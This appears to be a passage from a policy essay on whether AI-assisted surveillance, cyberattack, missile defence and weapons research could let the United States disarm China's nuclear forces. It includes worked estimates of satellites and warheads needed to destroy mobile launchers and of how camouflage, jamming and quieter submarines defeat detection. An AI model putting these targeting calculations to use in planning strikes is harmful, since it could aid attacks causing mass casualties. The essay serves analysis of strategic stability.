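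The radar would also lose a truck driving at right angles to its line of sight, because the truck would be moving neither towards nor away from the satellite. A launcher on a straight road could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. If it turned at a busy junction, the radar might not distinguish it from other vehicles when they reappeared. AI could narrow the choice by using each vehicle's size, speed and earlier route.

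Even occasional tracking failures would add up. Li's satellites would have to hand each launcher over to one another roughly every 13 minutes, or about 111 times a day. If 99 per cent of handovers succeeded, after a day the system would have followed only a third of the launchers without a break. At 99.9 per cent, it would have followed 89 per cent of them and lost about 14 of today's 132. The attacker could search for the lost launchers, but would have to detect and identify them all over again.

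China could also weaken the radar echo by enclosing the launcher in a flat-sided metal cabinet that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. Li estimated that reducing the echo to a fiftieth of its normal strength would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200. At the theoretical limit, a thousandth, the number would rise to 2,139. The front of the truck would be harder to disguise, so a satellite ahead of it would be more likely to detect it. An attacker with many more satellites would have one in a good position more often. Cheaper satellites have therefore weakened this part of Li's argument, but not the part about trees and buildings.

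### Striking a truck that is still moving

Li also considered what would happen if the United States attacked knowing where every launcher was. A missile from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away would take about 14 minutes to arrive. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about nine kilometres in that time, so it would be somewhere within a circle of that radius. At China's average road density in the early 2000s, the circle would contain about 45 kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere along nearly six kilometres of road, so eight warheads would cover every possible position. With a very dense road network, the attacker would need 16.

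Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers and no effective warning system. Under those assumptions, several hundred warheads would have been enough to destroy them all, and the United States had more than that. Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect the force and that China also had to hide it.

China's buildup has changed this result. Attacking 132 launchers would take 1,056 warheads at eight per launcher, or 2,112 at 16. The United States has roughly 1,350 on deployed missiles, which is just enough for the attack at eight per launcher but would leave few for China's silos, let alone Russia. If the launchers move at 20 kilometres an hour, Li's formula gives only two to four warheads per launcher, or 264 to 528 in all, so the result depends heavily on their actual speed.

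The number of warheads needed rises with the square of the time since the last sighting, because the launcher could be anywhere in a growing circle. Faster analysis would therefore help an attacker most by shortening that time. If analysts took 30 minutes to confirm a sighting before the 14-minute flight, Li's formula gives about 78 warheads for a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour. If AI cut the analysis to one minute, nine would be enough.

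But AI cannot shorten a missile's flight, and the United States does not send its nuclear missiles new target information after launch. Fetter and Sankaran say it has avoided this partly because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after their release, about ten minutes after launch. To use live tracking during an attack, the United States would have to develop and deploy new long-range missiles.

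A drone circling over the road would avoid much of the delay. With AI on board, it could search for a launcher and follow it even if China jammed its radio link. Fetter and Sankaran consider this combination of drones and AI possible in principle. But the drones would have to arrive in large numbers without alerting China that an attack was coming, and survive inside Chinese airspace. They seem more useful in a long conventional war, after American forces had damaged China's air defences, than in a surprise attack.

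The attacker might do better to strike before the launchers leave their garrisons. AI could detect preparations such as extra guards, fuel deliveries or a change in radio traffic. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this could lead an attacker to see an opportunity to strike, even if nobody could track the launchers after they dispersed. China would then have a reason to disperse its launchers earlier in a crisis, which American leaders could mistake for preparation to fire.

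### Tunnels, jamming and attacks on satellites

Satellites cannot detect a launcher or follow its movements while it is in a tunnel. An attacker could use AI to compare years of pictures of tunnel entrances and judge which ones missile units use, but could not tell which part of a long tunnel held a launcher. Kristensen and colleagues expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to disperse its launchers and fit their warheads.

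China could also jam the radar satellites. A ground jammer has an advantage because its signal travels only one way, while the radar's signal has to reach the ground and return. A jammer reveals its position, so China would have to run many of them, including in places with no missiles. Missile crews could counter satellites that intercept radio signals by using buried cables or very short transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could also produce fake military radio traffic, and that China could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one.

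Destroying the satellites is a more drastic option. In 2007 China shot down one of its own old weather satellites with a ground-based missile. Gallagher and Sankaran note in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that this confirmed China could threaten satellites in low orbit. Shooting down a few of 21 large satellites would leave serious gaps in coverage, but it would matter much less against a network of thousands that its owner could replenish dozens at a time. Attacking satellites would also be dangerous in a crisis, since the United States uses some of them to detect missile launches and communicate with its nuclear forces.

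### What the sea hides

Satellites are far less useful against submarines. Radar waves barely enter seawater, and even the clearest water absorbs most light within a couple of hundred metres. Some writers hope that radar could instead detect the waves a submarine makes on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran put the waves from a shallow, fast-moving submarine at 10 to 20 centimetres high. A radar satellite might detect them by concentrating on a small patch of sea, but its operators would already have to know roughly where to look. A submarine moving at five knots (about nine kilometres an hour) at a depth of 100 metres would make no detectable surface waves, so AI would have no signal to analyse.

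Forces searching for submarines rely mainly on sound, which can travel hundreds of kilometres under water. Changes in temperature and pressure bend its path, which can trap a submarine's sound in the zone around it. Sound also travels much more slowly than radar waves, taking about eleven minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. Near the coast, shipping, waves and echoes from the seabed add background noise.

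AI could learn to recognise the faint, regular sound of a pump or propeller against this background, and could compare recordings from many hydrophones faster than human operators can. But there are limits to what software can recover. With random noise, detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as long. If the power of a submarine's broad-spectrum noise fell to a hundredth of its previous level, a listener would need 10,000 times as long to detect it at the same distance. A detection that once took a minute would take about a week, and the submarine would have left long before then. A steady tone is easier to detect because its energy builds up at one frequency, so submarine designers work hard to remove such tones.

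China's submarines could become much quieter. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Type 094 boats were a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian and American ones. If sound weakens with the square of distance, a hundredfold reduction in noise power cuts the distance at which a hydrophone can detect a submarine to a tenth, and the area it covers to a hundredth. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres. Ignoring overlap, covering it would take about 2,800 hydrophones with a detection range of 20 kilometres (an invented figure), or about 280,000 with a range of two kilometres.

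Kristensen and colleagues write that some experts expect the delayed Type 096 to be as quiet as Russia's newest missile submarines, and they mention reports of Russian help with its propulsion. Quieter Chinese submarines could therefore partly offset improvements in AI-assisted detection. For the next several years, however, the United States would be searching mainly for the noisier Type 094.

Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. This disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a thousandfold improvement in sensitivity would increase the range only tenfold. Today's sensors typically work within about a kilometre. Quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of individual atoms to measure very small changes, may be much more sensitive. They would also pick up more magnetic noise from rocks and waves, though AI could help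 filter it out. Even so, quantum sensors seem better suited to confirming a submarine's position than to searching an ocean.

AI may help most with underwater drones. Radio does not reach far below the surface, so a drone has to navigate, listen and decide what to follow largely by itself. The United States could place many of them outside Chinese ports and near narrow passages for far less than the cost of using crewed attack submarines. But small drones that run for months on batteries generally move too slowly to follow a submarine for long, and fast ones soon run out of power. A drone that hears something also has to report it, either by rising to send a radio signal or by using sound, which carries little data and can reveal the drone.

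A report of a submarine's position also goes out of date quickly. An hour after a detection, a submarine travelling at ten knots could be anywhere in an area of about 1,100 square kilometres. After a day at five knots, the area would be about 155,000 square kilometres. To attack, a ship, aircraft or another submarine would have to get close enough to find the target again and release a torpedo.

China can make its submarines harder to find by keeping them in waters it controls. Kristensen and colleagues expect China to use protected areas in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea during a conflict, and say that warships and aircraft already seem to accompany its missile submarines in the South China Sea. These escorts could hunt American submarines and clear away drones, although their noise might help an enemy listening for the Chinese submarines. A more serious drawback of the Bohai is its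 average depth of less than 20 metres, which leaves a large submarine few places to dive and may make the waves it creates more likely to show on the surface.

China also has very few submarines to hide. Kristensen and colleagues report that American, Japanese, Australian and British forces already try to track them as if they carried nuclear weapons. If China had one boat at sea and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of sinking it, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all twelve of its missiles survived. That chance alone might deter an American president, but it would give a Chinese government little assurance that it could retaliate. Missiles on trucks spread the risk across many more launchers.

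### Whether seekers gain more than hiders

The seeker's best advantage may be its archive of years of satellite pictures and radio recordings, which it can search again whenever its software improves. It might find that missile units always use the same bridges, or that certain vehicles appear two days before an exercise. China cannot now hide what its crews did in 2023, and to change their habits it first has to realise what those habits revealed.

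China can also use AI to hide its launchers. It could buy commercial satellite images of its own bases, run recognition software on them and change whatever revealed a launcher. It could also plan routes around the satellites' orbits and test decoys before using them. Because China knows where its launchers are, it can measure its software's mistakes directly, whereas American analysts often cannot learn whether a vehicle they flagged was a launcher.

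For a first strike to succeed, the United States has to find almost every launcher at the same moment, while China needs only a few to escape. Better AI could therefore help the side that is searching more than the side that is hiding in peacetime intelligence, and still fall well short of what a first strike requires.

Neither side will gain the full benefit of AI as soon as the technology exists. Perry World House argues that the benefit depends on how quickly armed forces can absorb AI into their training and routines, which takes years. This gives China time to adapt, provided it knows what it is adapting to. It can track satellites, but it may not learn of a better way to analyse their data, because that can be kept secret.

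This uncertainty could lead China to respond even if American tracking works poorly. Fetter and Sankaran think camouflage and deception should defeat persistent tracking, but they are unsure whether governments will trust these measures without also building more weapons. Li warned in 2007 that if American claims convinced Chinese leaders that the United States could follow every mobile missile, they might start keeping warheads on the missiles in peacetime, which would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

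## AI in command, cyberattack, missile defence and weapons research

Even if an American first strike fails to find some of China's missiles, China can retaliate only if their crews receive an order to launch and the warheads get past American interceptors. AI could make both less likely, and it could also speed up attack planning and the development of new weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would end mutually assured destruction. They told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that they expect retaliation to remain hard to prevent, though they would be less sure if AI progress became extremely fast. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike affordable by the mid-2030s.

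### Planning an attack faster

To disarm China, American forces would have to hit silos, missile trucks, submarines, airfields and command posts at nearly the same time, because China could launch any weapons not yet hit. Planners have to match hundreds of weapons to targets, allow for different flight times, and revise the plan whenever a truck moves. AI could revise the plan in seconds as new sightings came in.

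The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their conventional forces and their nuclear command and control. They hope to process more information faster, which the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage".

Faster planning would not shorten a missile's flight. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, points out that someone also has to pass each new position of a moving target to a weapon that can still use it. American nuclear missiles cannot change targets in flight.

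AI could also make a plan look better than it is. The essay describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. They missed events that the aid did not flag, followed its advice even when completely reliable indicators contradicted it, and did worse than people without the aid. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the identification system of American Patriot missile batteries led to attacks on friendly forces. The US military could study and correct those errors afterwards, but a president considering a first strike would have to decide before anyone had found the software's errors.

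### Interfering with warnings and launch orders

The later China is willing to retaliate, the longer a cyberattack on its command and control would have to work. To prevent a launch on warning, the attack would only have to hide or confuse the warning until American warheads landed, perhaps twelve minutes after Chinese radars could have detected them. But China's leaders seem willing to retaliate much later, so the attacker might have to keep the missile force cut off for days. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, similarly argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that disabling communications is temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

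Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control. AI would help little in attacking the deepest bunkers, some about 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is reaching them rather than finding them. Software is more exposed, since a single unnoticed flaw can let an attacker in.

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Pimpale thinks an attacker with such tools probably could not take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse it, delay it or make its operators trust it less.

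Finding flaws in ordinary software is much easier than reaching a nuclear command network. Governments already isolate these networks from the internet to a significant degree, and Fearon argues that they could isolate them more rigorously. They could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed code tables. Even so, the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet. Stuxnet did its damage over months, though, and its makers did not need every centrifuge to fail at a chosen minute.

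A cyberattack timed to coincide with a first strike would probably require access to China's network well beforehand. If China discovered the intrusion, it could conclude that an attack was coming. The attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, so it would have to build a model from incomplete intelligence. China could also use AI to find and repair flaws in its network. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could do this with their own systems.

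Having several independent systems also helps the defender. American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Much less is publicly known about China's, so the American figure is weak evidence that Chinese launch orders would get through.

A country can also arrange to retaliate without a working link to its leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response, and the commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and received no reply from the general staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. China's leaders have preferred tight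 political control over their warheads, so they would probably accept such an arrangement only if they seriously feared losing contact with their forces.

Cyberattacks could also discourage a first strike. Fearon observes that if each country suspects the other of having penetrated its networks, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. A disarming strike would depend on more networks than almost any other operation, and an American president could not rule out that China had penetrated some of them.

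### Telling warheads from decoys

Missile defence would remove the threat of retaliation only if interceptors stopped nearly every warhead that China managed to fire. AI could help by predicting trajectories, combining data from different sensors and distinguishing warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy adds that AI might help scientists develop materials for lighter, more agile interceptors.

Software that sorts warheads from decoys would have to be extremely accurate. If it correctly recognises each warhead 95 per cent of the time, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of recognising all of a group of ten. Operators could set it to treat every doubtful object as a warhead, but they would then waste interceptors on decoys.

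As with camouflaged launchers, China controls many of the examples American software would learn from. It could save its best decoys for a war, or alter its missile tests so that the software learned misleading signs. In space there is also no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI can tell them apart by small differences in temperature or movement, but only if a sensor records those differences.

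There is little evidence yet on whether AI can overcome these problems, since Golden Dome's space-based interceptors have not begun flight tests. Even successful tests would not show that the system could handle unfamiliar decoys.

China could respond to better interceptors by changing how it delivers its weapons. Fearon suggests missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably, weapons that travel part of the way in orbit, underwater drones, and small bombs hidden in the attacker's country beforehand. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Some of these options would be dangerous in themselves. A government that hid a bomb abroad would have to trust whoever looked after it, and the bomb could start the war it was meant to deter if it were found in peacetime.

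### Cheaper weapons through AI research

Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost rather than physics. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country can add missiles for a tenth of what its opponent must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects a country with a large lead in AI to gain this kind of cost advantage in satellites, missiles and interceptors all at once.

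AI's progress in research makes the idea worth taking seriously. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In July leading technologists warned that "they could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association. If AI can improve itself and do engineering, weapons design could speed up considerably. But unlike a proof, an interceptor has to be built and flown before engineers can check that it works.

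The argument depends on a larger saving than Pimpale's figures support. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but getting it to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, the companies would also have to reduce their remaining costs, which include materials, components and factory work, by 70 to 80 per cent.

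Pimpale replies that most of the price of components also pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a good reason to expect large savings on specialised equipment. The savings would be smaller for a constellation of thousands of identical satellites, because mass production already spreads the design costs over many units.

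In the Congressional Budget Office's design for space-based interceptors, a tenfold fall in costs would reduce the cost of stopping one more simultaneous launch from about $17 billion to $1.7 billion, still far more than China would pay for another missile. But it would also reduce the cost of the satellites for a layer that can engage ten missiles from about $172 billion to $17 billion. The United States could easily afford that, and the layer could engage all of China's remaining missiles if a first strike had left only ten.

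Production also takes time. Fearon notes that a brilliant weapon design still requires factories, production processes and thousands of decisions about how an armed force will use it. China could use that time to build more missiles. In Pimpale's view, this would work only in the short term, because a country without equally good AI would pay more for each new silo than its opponent would pay to defeat it.

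AI-driven research could also reduce the number of people a first strike would kill. Pimpale argues that if missiles could land within a few metres of their targets, very small warheads could destroy silos with little or no fallout. Deaths might then fall from millions to tens of thousands. That could make a president less reluctant to order a strike, but hundreds of small nuclear explosions would still break the nuclear taboo. Small warheads would work badly against moving trucks carrying missiles, because a smaller blast covers less road.

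### Why an attacker would need several breakthroughs at once

Each of these methods leaves some Chinese weapons for the others to stop. China has about 409 warheads for its land-based intercontinental missiles. The table assumes that all of them are ready to fire and that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. It leaves out submarines, and its success rates are invented.

| Warheads destroyed by the first strike | Survivors that never receive a launch order | Fired warheads that interceptors stop | Average number arriving | Chance that none arrives |
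|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | none | 20 | about one in a billion |
| 95% | half | none | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | none | 90% | 2 | 13% |
| 80% | half | 90% | 4 | 1.6% |
| 95% | half | 90% | 1 | 36% |

Even when all three methods work well, the attacker has a 64 per cent chance of being hit by at least one warhead. Doing very well at one method does not make up for failing at another. If the first strike destroys only 80 per cent of the warheads, an average of four get through, even if the cyberattack and interceptors work as well as before.

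The cyberattack might instead stop either all the survivors or none of them. If both outcomes are equally likely, the chance that no warheads get through rises to about 56 per cent. The attacker would then be relying mainly on software it had never used against the real Chinese network. If the software failed, an average of two warheads would get through.

An attacker cannot settle such doubts by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a system works at least 99 per cent of the time, engineers need 299 successes in a row. They can test a component that often, but nobody can rehearse a first strike against China even once. Fearon stresses that such an attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps. An attack with 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time if every step had to work. Real plans include backups, so this overstates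 the difficulty, but planners would have to guess which failures the backups could handle.

Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had detected every Chinese deception, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

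But an incomplete strike could still limit the damage from retaliation. Winter-Levy acknowledges that specialists argue over how much it matters whether the United States loses two cities or 20. If AI reduced the expected damage, it could make American threats in a crisis more believable, and so weaken mutual vulnerability well before it made a disarming strike reliable.

### The argument over superintelligence

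In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that a country that was alone in having superintelligence might develop new weapons so much faster than its rivals that it could end nuclear deterrence. The fastest route to that position would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help and a small lead quickly becomes an enormous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the paper's main argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

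The strategy assumes that no great power would wait for this to happen. A country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could interfere with the training of its models, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence based on this danger, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country would leave its most advanced AI projects open to sabotage, and the threat would discourage every country from seeking a decisive lead.

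MAIM would give China a way to protect its second strike. Chinese strategists ask the United States not to undermine China's ability to retaliate, but they cannot compel it to comply. Under MAIM, China could threaten the AI project that might produce weapons capable of disarming China, before those weapons existed.

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, objected in March 2025 that the threat is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the argument that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misunderstanding. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence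 Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also warns that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They want governments to reduce them by discussing red lines, agreeing on a ladder of responses and allowing inspections. They also argue that somewhat vague red lines can still work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

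The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone can see a blackout, but a breakthrough in AI training happens inside a data centre and may look like ordinary work until it is finished. Inspections would help, but countries that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need to threaten sabotage.

Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because each side could wait, absorb an attack and still retaliate. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may lose its chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their proposal relies on acting first and say it should not be judged by the standards of nuclear retaliation. But crisis stability is supposed to prevent pressure to act early. Better security at AI companies could increase that pressure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very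 resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. After a scientific breakthrough, people would still have to confirm the results and manufacture something useful. Two other critics of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, point out that China is probably only months behind the United States in AI. If that remains true, China could use similar tools to improve its defences soon after the United States used them to plan an attack.

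Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI creates a military advantage with how quickly the threatened country can adapt. If the advantage comes first, the threatened country is temporarily more vulnerable. Very fast AI progress or a slow bureaucracy could cause this. Even then, he expects physical limits, the impossibility of testing and leaders' caution to remain obstacles.

Edward Geist of RAND argues that finding every weapon at once may be too hard a calculation for any computer, however intelligent. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's related argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine", helping armed forces deceive each other more than it helps them see. Winter-Levy is not sure that the problem is impossible to compute. Even if it can be computed, a disarming strike could still fail because the calculation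 needs accurate data, which the defender can corrupt.

The sceptics also doubt that a lead in AI would bring political control. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success coercing it. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. This argument holds only while the weaker side can still retaliate, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think superintelligence might take away that ability. The argument shows that economic and conventional superiority would not be enough for political control, but it does not rule out a technical breakthrough.

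The strongest objection to *Superintelligence Strategy* is that it treats intelligence as the scarce resource. A superintelligent planner would still have to wait for satellites, interceptors and factories to be built, and would lack data from a war that had never happened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more convincing when they predict that governments would not wait to find out whether these obstacles were enough to stop such a planner.

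### When governments expect a breakthrough

A RAND working group warned of this danger in 2018, before the present generation of AI. It said better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, GovExec's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported. Those countries might then take drastic steps to keep up with the United States, whether or not the analysis was good enough to make disarming them possible.

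The United States could keep an improvement in data analysis secret, so Chinese planners might prepare for an improvement that had not happened. They would also hear American companies and officials predicting that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world.

The simplest preparation is to build more weapons. This would probably restore China's ability to retaliate, but American officials who already suspect China of seeking parity would see that as another reason to expand their own forces. Pimpale expects major powers to react this way before anyone has built the systems they fear. He also expects them to rely more on launch on warning and to threaten each other's satellites and AI industries.

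A government that fears losing contact with its missiles could let lower-ranking officers launch them. This would make both retaliation and accidental launches more likely, because more people could fire. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 20 commanders each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack and being able to fire. If all of them have authority to launch, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one can retaliate. But if each has a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in a given year, the risk for the whole force is about 2 per cent a year, or roughly one accidental launch every 50 years.

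Some strategists favour automating part of the response. In 2019 two American authors, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster and stealthier weapons might leave the United States too little time to respond to an attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes their suggestion that the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Such a system might be less likely to miss a real attack, but engineers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, and it could respond to a false alarm before anyone had time to question the warning.

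*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that countries will take such risks mainly when they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government sure it can retaliate has little to gain from handing decisions to a machine, and armed forces generally want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. When nuclear forces are unequal, the weaker side therefore has more reason to automate. If the United States used AI to make China's forces more vulnerable, it could push China to automate in the ways most dangerous to Americans.

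China could also try to stop the breakthrough through sabotage or cyberattacks on AI companies, though either could start a wider conflict. These are more plausible than a nuclear attack, which would not be sensible because American submarines would survive to retaliate. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a side might respond in extreme ways if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that it was losing. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation leading to disaster. But he adds that Chinese leaders might prefer to let the United States make the discoveries and then copy them, expecting China to put them to better use.

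Researchers disagree about whether a faster race would make such reactions more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster and more open progress could help. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks that speed makes companies and governments cut corners, and that a country close to losing its deterrent could feel compelled to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power has strong reasons to keep its progress secret.

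RAND researchers have proposed ways to make an AI breakthrough less frightening. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that each make its infrastructure able to withstand an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and proposes adding the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Better protection for American data centres would make sabotage less tempting, but it would not reassure China about its missiles. It could also alarm Chinese leaders who saw sabotage as their last protection against being disarmed.

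During the Cold War, a temporary American advantage did not lead to an attack. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times much better at tracking Soviet missile submarines than most people realised. Winter-Levy notes that it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which eventually adapted. Washington kept much of this advantage secret, so Soviet leaders had less reason to panic. An American advantage from AI could give rivals more reason to panic, because companies and officials are advertising it before it exists. Lalwani therefore urges governments to be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon that they must be the first to build.

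## How Chinese analysts and both governments are responding to AI

On 23 November 2026 Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of the New York Times, published a review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that the researchers worry most that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing sees AI as making it much harder for its missiles to survive.

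The worry that AI could weaken a country's second strike by helping an opponent search for its nuclear weapons is older than the present generation of AI. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) surveys Chinese writing on the subject and cites articles from 2019 and 2020 that discuss this danger.

### Ninety seconds

Buckley cites two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. They write that the United States could use AI and other technologies to shorten its own nuclear decisions from the usual 15 to 30 minutes "to 90 seconds or less".

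A faster American decision would matter most in an attack on moving missile trucks. By Li Bin's 2007 formula, cutting the delay before the launch order from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would reduce the warheads needed for each truck from about 34 to ten. At ten warheads each, attacking China's 132 launchers would still take 1,320 warheads, which is nearly all the warheads on deployed American missiles.

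But a country planning a surprise attack chooses when to strike, so its leaders can take days to decide. The 15 to 30 minutes looks more like the time a president would have with enemy missiles already on the way. If so, the two researchers are describing a United States that reacts more hastily to an alarm, and China would have more to fear from an American mistake than from a better-aimed first strike.

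### What the studies show about China's leaders

Buckley's review is better evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about than of what Xi Jinping believes. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review contains no official Chinese statement and does not show that AI can already find hidden or mobile missiles. RAND (2026) used similar material in its study of the PLA and AI, analysing more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, along with public statements by senior officers. Such texts show what the army allows its researchers to discuss, but not what the Central Military Commission has decided. Researchers who want money for Chinese AI also have a reason to stress how good American AI is.

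The silo fields show that expert opinion can be a poor guide to Chinese policy. Senior Chinese specialists were still calling the existing deterrent largely credible after construction had begun, so published opinion suggested less concern than the government's actions did. Published opinion could now be more alarmed than the government is, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

Chinese officials' public statements about AI and strategic stability have mostly concerned miscalculation. Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risks of miscalculation and escalation. A 2021 government paper made much the same point. Officials may still worry as much as researchers do about losing China's missiles, but the government has little reason to say so, because China's deterrent depends partly on American doubt that a first strike would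 succeed.

Yuan also found Chinese experts more confident than Buckley's review suggests. They generally think strategic stability can hold, partly because countries still make only limited use of AI in their nuclear forces, and partly because nuclear powers already protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping spares. The two accounts are compatible, since an expert can expect the balance to survive and still consider American AI the biggest danger to it. But Yuan's survey makes it harder to claim that Chinese experts as a group think their deterrent is failing.

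### Being disarmed and being misled

Chinese authors warn that AI could help the United States disarm China, and that it could cause a war neither government wanted, through an accident or a misjudgement. These two dangers call for nearly opposite precautions.

According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that AI could help the United States disarm China. They expect AI-assisted surveillance to expose launch sites on land and at sea, which the United States could then hit with long-range conventional or nuclear weapons. AI could also give American missile defences more accurate warning of any missiles China fired in retaliation. Some authors expect great powers to pursue these abilities even if they don't plan to strike first, because they don't trust each other to hold back.

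Yuan cites the American and Israeli war against Iran, which lost much of its top leadership in the first hours, to show how important AI has become in military operations. China has particular reason to study that case because, under its "chairman responsibility system", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order the use of nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. An attacker that could find Xi and cut him off from his forces might delay retaliation without finding any missile trucks, unless China has made secret arrangements for that case.

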